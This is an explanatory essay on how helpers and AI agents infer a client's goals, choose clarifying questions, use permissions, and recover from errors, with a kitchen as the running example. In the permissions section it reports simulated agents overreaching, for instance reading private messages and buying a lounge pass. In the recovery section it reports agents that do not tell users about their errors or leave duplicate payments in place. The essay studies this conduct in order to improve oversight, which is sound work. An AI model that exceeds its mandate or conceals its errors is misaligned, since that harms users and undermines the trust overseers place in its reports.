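Their example is an airport with one entrance and two gates, one ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the wcd is 4. A single barrier directly ahead of the entrance makes passengers turn at once, which reduces the wcd to 0. Neither route gets longer, because passengers make the same moves in a different order. Keren and colleagues allow only changes that don't lengthen any route, and among those that reduce the wcd most, they prefer the smallest.

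An ordinary planner can calculate the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) of two goals by planning for two imaginary agents, one for each goal. The agents start together, and each step they take together counts as slightly less than two separate steps. The difference is too small to make either agent leave its shortest route, so the joint plan with the lowest total keeps them together for as long as possible. The wcd is the number of steps they take before separating. With more than two goals, the planner repeats this for each pair, and the wcd is the highest result.

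Suppose that in Ana's kitchen, pancakes need flour, eggs, milk and the frying pan, while cake needs flour, eggs, milk, sugar and a tin. She can fetch them in any order, so she could take out the three shared ingredients before revealing her goal, and the wcd is 3. A house rule that the pan or tin comes out first would reduce it to 0 without adding a step. If she might also make an omelette, which needs eggs, cheese and the pan, the rule would only reduce the wcd to 2, because she could take out the pan and the eggs for either an omelette or pancakes.

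This remedy takes away some of the client's freedom and requires knowing the possible goals in advance. The guarantee also assumes that the agent takes an optimal route, that its actions have predictable results and that the observer sees everything. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, Keren et al. extend the method to agents that deviate from the optimal route, deliberately or not.

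### Drawing out the goal

A helper can sometimes leave the client a choice that will reveal her goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, developed a robot that does this while it works. It looks for critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot scores each situation by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

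M = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ), summed over all pairs of goals i and j.

Here πᵢ gives the probability of each next action if the goal is i, and D measures how much two such distributions differ. If every goal leads to the same next action, M is zero and watching the person take that action doesn't help identify the goal.

The robot plans a few moves ahead, looking for actions that suit many goals and lead the person to make choices that reveal hers. In one example, the robot infers that she is making either oatmeal or a yogurt parfait. Both need a spoon, so it fetches one and leaves her to choose between the salt and the sugar. She takes the sugar, which shows that she is making the parfait, and the robot fetches a glass.

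Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes. The person and the robot took turns, and a meal needed 18.7 steps on average. Their method added 0.70 unnecessary steps. A robot that gave more weight to gaining information quickly added 7.02, often because it fetched things the recipe didn't need. A turn-based version of Bayesian Delegation, the method Wang and colleagues developed for cooking teams, added 11.0.

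The simulation made the task easier in some ways. The simulated person never changed her mind, the correct recipe was always on the robot's list, and the robot's goal predictor had learned from sequences generated from the same recipes. Ghose and colleagues report only two meals made with a real robot, and one of the researchers was its partner. Their method added one step in one meal and three in the other, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives.

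The method is useful when talking is difficult or would interrupt the person, but the robot holds back its more specific help until she makes a choice that reveals her goal. Like legible movement, the method addresses errors about the goal but not errors about which part of the work she has delegated.

### Choosing a question

A clarifying question can address any of these errors, but it has to be the right question. One way to choose is by expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer reduces the helper's uncertainty:

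gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer), summed over the possible answers.

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the helper is certain and 1 when two possibilities are equally likely.

Suppose Ana says, "Could you get the eggs ready?" The helper doesn't know what she is making, or whether she wants the eggs beaten whole or separated. It gives the four combinations these probabilities:

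| | Beat the eggs whole | Separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Cake | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If the helper asks "Shall I beat the eggs whole or separate them?", it will always get them right, although the answer gains only about 0.93 bits. Asking "What are you making?" gains 1 bit, because pancakes and cake are equally likely. But beating the eggs whole remains the better guess after either answer, so the helper would do the same thing as before and still be right only 65% of the time. A helper that picks the question with the highest information gain would therefore ask the one that doesn't improve its choice.

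The helper should therefore compare questions by how much the answers would improve its actions. If it also has to decide whether to heat the oven, asking what Ana is making might be more useful. The helper could also rank questions with Ghose and colleagues' disagreement measure, applying it to answers instead of next actions. However, the measure ignores how likely each goal is, so a question that distinguishes two unlikely recipes would score as highly as one that distinguishes pancakes from cake.

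Asking more often isn't enough by itself, as Ji and colleagues' benchmark of coding agents showed.

### Asking before it is too late

Whether the helper should interrupt to ask a question depends on the probabilities and on how bad a mistake would be, as in Horvitz's rule. It can also depend on how soon the helper would learn the answer without asking. For cases with a deadline, *Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints* (Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the helper compare the time it expects to need with the time it has left, and check whether any hypothesis is likely enough to act on.

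| | One hypothesis is likely enough | No hypothesis is likely enough |
|---|---|---|
| The helper expects to recognise the plan in time | Keep watching, and assume the likeliest plan if the deadline arrives | Watching may be enough, but if it isn't, the helper will have no good basis for a decision |
| The helper expects to be too late | Act on the likeliest plan | Ask |

The helper learns both estimates from experience. Each time it recognises a plan, it updates the average time from each earlier observation to recognition. It also counts how often each plan turned out to be the right one in similar circumstances.

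For example, suppose heating the oven is useful only if the helper starts within ten minutes. On 25 earlier mornings when Ana took out flour, eggs and sugar, it took another 15 minutes on average before only one recipe fitted, so the helper expects to be too late if it waits until then. Ana baked a cake on 16 of those mornings, which gives a probability of 0.64. If the helper needs a probability of at least 0.8 to act without asking, it should ask her now. If she had baked a cake on 22 of the mornings, the probability would be 0.88 and the helper could turn on the oven without asking.

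Fagundes and colleagues warn that people may reply slowly, or may ignore requests that are too frequent, inaccurate or intrusive, but their rule doesn't account for slow replies. If Ana usually takes three minutes to answer, the helper should treat its ten-minute deadline as seven minutes.

The study tested the estimates in a simulation based on a soccer player's plans. One estimate of recognition time fluctuated over the first six updates and then settled at about 21 time steps. The study didn't test whether a helper that followed the rule asked at better times.

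### Limiting what a mistaken helper can do

A client can also restrict the helper's actions. If Ana locks the oven, the helper can't turn it on, whatever it believes. Such restrictions are useful when nobody knows which error to expect.

Permissions work best against errors about the scope of a task. They are less useful when the helper picks the wrong object, because the client may allow that kind of action. For example, an agent allowed to delete old branches of a code repository can still delete the wrong one.

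Permissions also depend on the person who sets them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

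One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Permission design | Participants | Overreach actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Overreach actions approved when prompted |
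|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Review by a model | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people who used model review, though the second difference was no longer significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules led to fewer prompts than approving every action, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

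The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Every attempt to access private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of these attempts without affecting the agent's task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule.

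It is less clear that these approvals were mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if it went beyond the original task, but a client can extend the agent's mandate by approving something new. All 31 participants in this group who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and they may have thought it was a good idea. No real money or messages were at stake, which may also have made people more willing to approve.

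Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more for the rule-writing group alone. The result was similar among the 94 people from the original recruitment. But the three designs differ in several ways, so the study doesn't show that writing rules made people more permissive.

A system that enforces such rules also has to recognise which actions they cover. In the simulation, Yan had fixed the categories beforehand. In a separate test, a language model sorted software tools into categories by their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the system missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

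Even a perfectly enforced permission doesn't correct the belief that caused an error. If Ana locks the oven, a helper that expects a cake may still grease the tin and use the pancake milk for icing. It may also misinterpret the lock and conclude, for instance, that the oven is broken. The lock prevents one consequence of the helper's mistake, but Ana still needs to tell it about the pancakes.

### Noticing a misunderstanding

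The helper may discover its mistake only when the client says something unexpected. Liliana Ardissono, Guido Boella and Rossana Damiano modelled this in *A Plan-Based Model of Misunderstandings in Cooperative Dialogue* (1998). In their model, an utterance is coherent if it continues a plan already under way or responds to a goal that the other person has expressed or the speaker has inferred. If the listener finds no such connection, it considers whether one of them has misunderstood the other.

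The listener then takes on the new goal of restoring a shared interpretation of the conversation. It revises its own interpretation if it has misunderstood, or tries to get the other person to revise hers if she has. Repair is part of cooperation because two people can't work on a plan together for long if they disagree about what they have said.

Suppose the helper says, "The oven's nearly hot," and Ana replies, "What do you need the oven for?" Her question makes little sense if she is baking. The helper should revisit its earlier inferences, notice that flour, eggs and sugar also fit pancakes, and check everything it did because it assumed she was making a cake. If it only apologises and turns off the oven, it may still pour the batter into a tin.

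This kind of repair takes little effort when the misunderstanding shows up quickly, but a wrong interpretation can keep making sense for a long time. "Is the batter ready?" fits both pancakes and cake, so Ana and the helper could discuss the batter at length without noticing that they have different plans.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) added a second language model to customer service agents for airlines and shops. At the start of each turn, the second model checks the conversation for ambiguous requests and requests that the agent can't fulfil. If it finds one, it inserts a recovery plan into the agent's reasoning. For an ambiguous request, the plan is to record what is unclear and which actions the agent has put on hold. For an unsupported request, the agent transfers the user to a person.

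This substantially improved task success across different combinations of models, including on types of error that the second model's instructions didn't mention. It requires an extra model call on every turn, but developers don't have to retrain the agent or change its main instructions.

### Undoing the damage

A helper that has acted on a mistaken belief has to correct the effects of its action as well as the belief. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested how well AI agents do this. They collected 129 errors that language models had made while carrying out tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They then restored the situation just after each error and had other models continue from there. The errors include many kinds of wrong values and unwanted changes, so the findings concern mistakes in general, not just misread intent.

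Twelve models each continued under four conditions, for 5,760 runs. The agent received no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan. The plan described the error and, where one existed, a verified way to undo it. A full recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task and leaving protected data intact. In tasks with a live simulated user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error, follow the rules and make no false claims.

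| Help given | Errors corrected, all models | Full recoveries, all models | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Full recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the 12 models tested, which didn't include the strongest available in late 2026. Pointing out an error, or even its location, made almost no difference for most models. Giving them a repair plan helped much more, probably because it also showed how to fix the error. Similarly, Ana's helper learns less from "No, not the oven!" than from "I'm making pancakes, so turn off the oven and put the tin away."

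Some of the errors had no possible fix, and Dokme and colleagues couldn't establish whether others had one. Recovery was unreliable even on the 57 errors with a known fix. GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 54% of those it faced when it had a plan, and six of the 12 models recovered from fewer than 10%.

Clients can't count on an agent to tell them about an error either. In phone-support and banking tasks without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, some models acknowledged the error but didn't correct it. One acknowledged it in 61% of runs and corrected it in none. Finishing the task isn't a reliable sign that the agent has fixed its error. In a set of personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some duplicate payments.

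Asking permission before a repair also adds work. When GPT-6.1-sol had only the location of an error, it usually fixed the error first and told the user afterwards. With a repair plan that required it to ask first, its full recoveries took a median of 15 calls to the model, compared with 11 without a plan. The extra calls may be worthwhile if the agent could be wrong about what the user wants, since an unrequested repair can itself be a delegation mismatch.

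Some errors cannot be repaired once the agent has acted on them. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 sequences of actions step by step to see when correction became impossible. In the nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, it was the mistaken action itself. Similarly, a helper that has poured all the milk into the wrong batter cannot undo the mistake, however quickly it understands what Ana meant.
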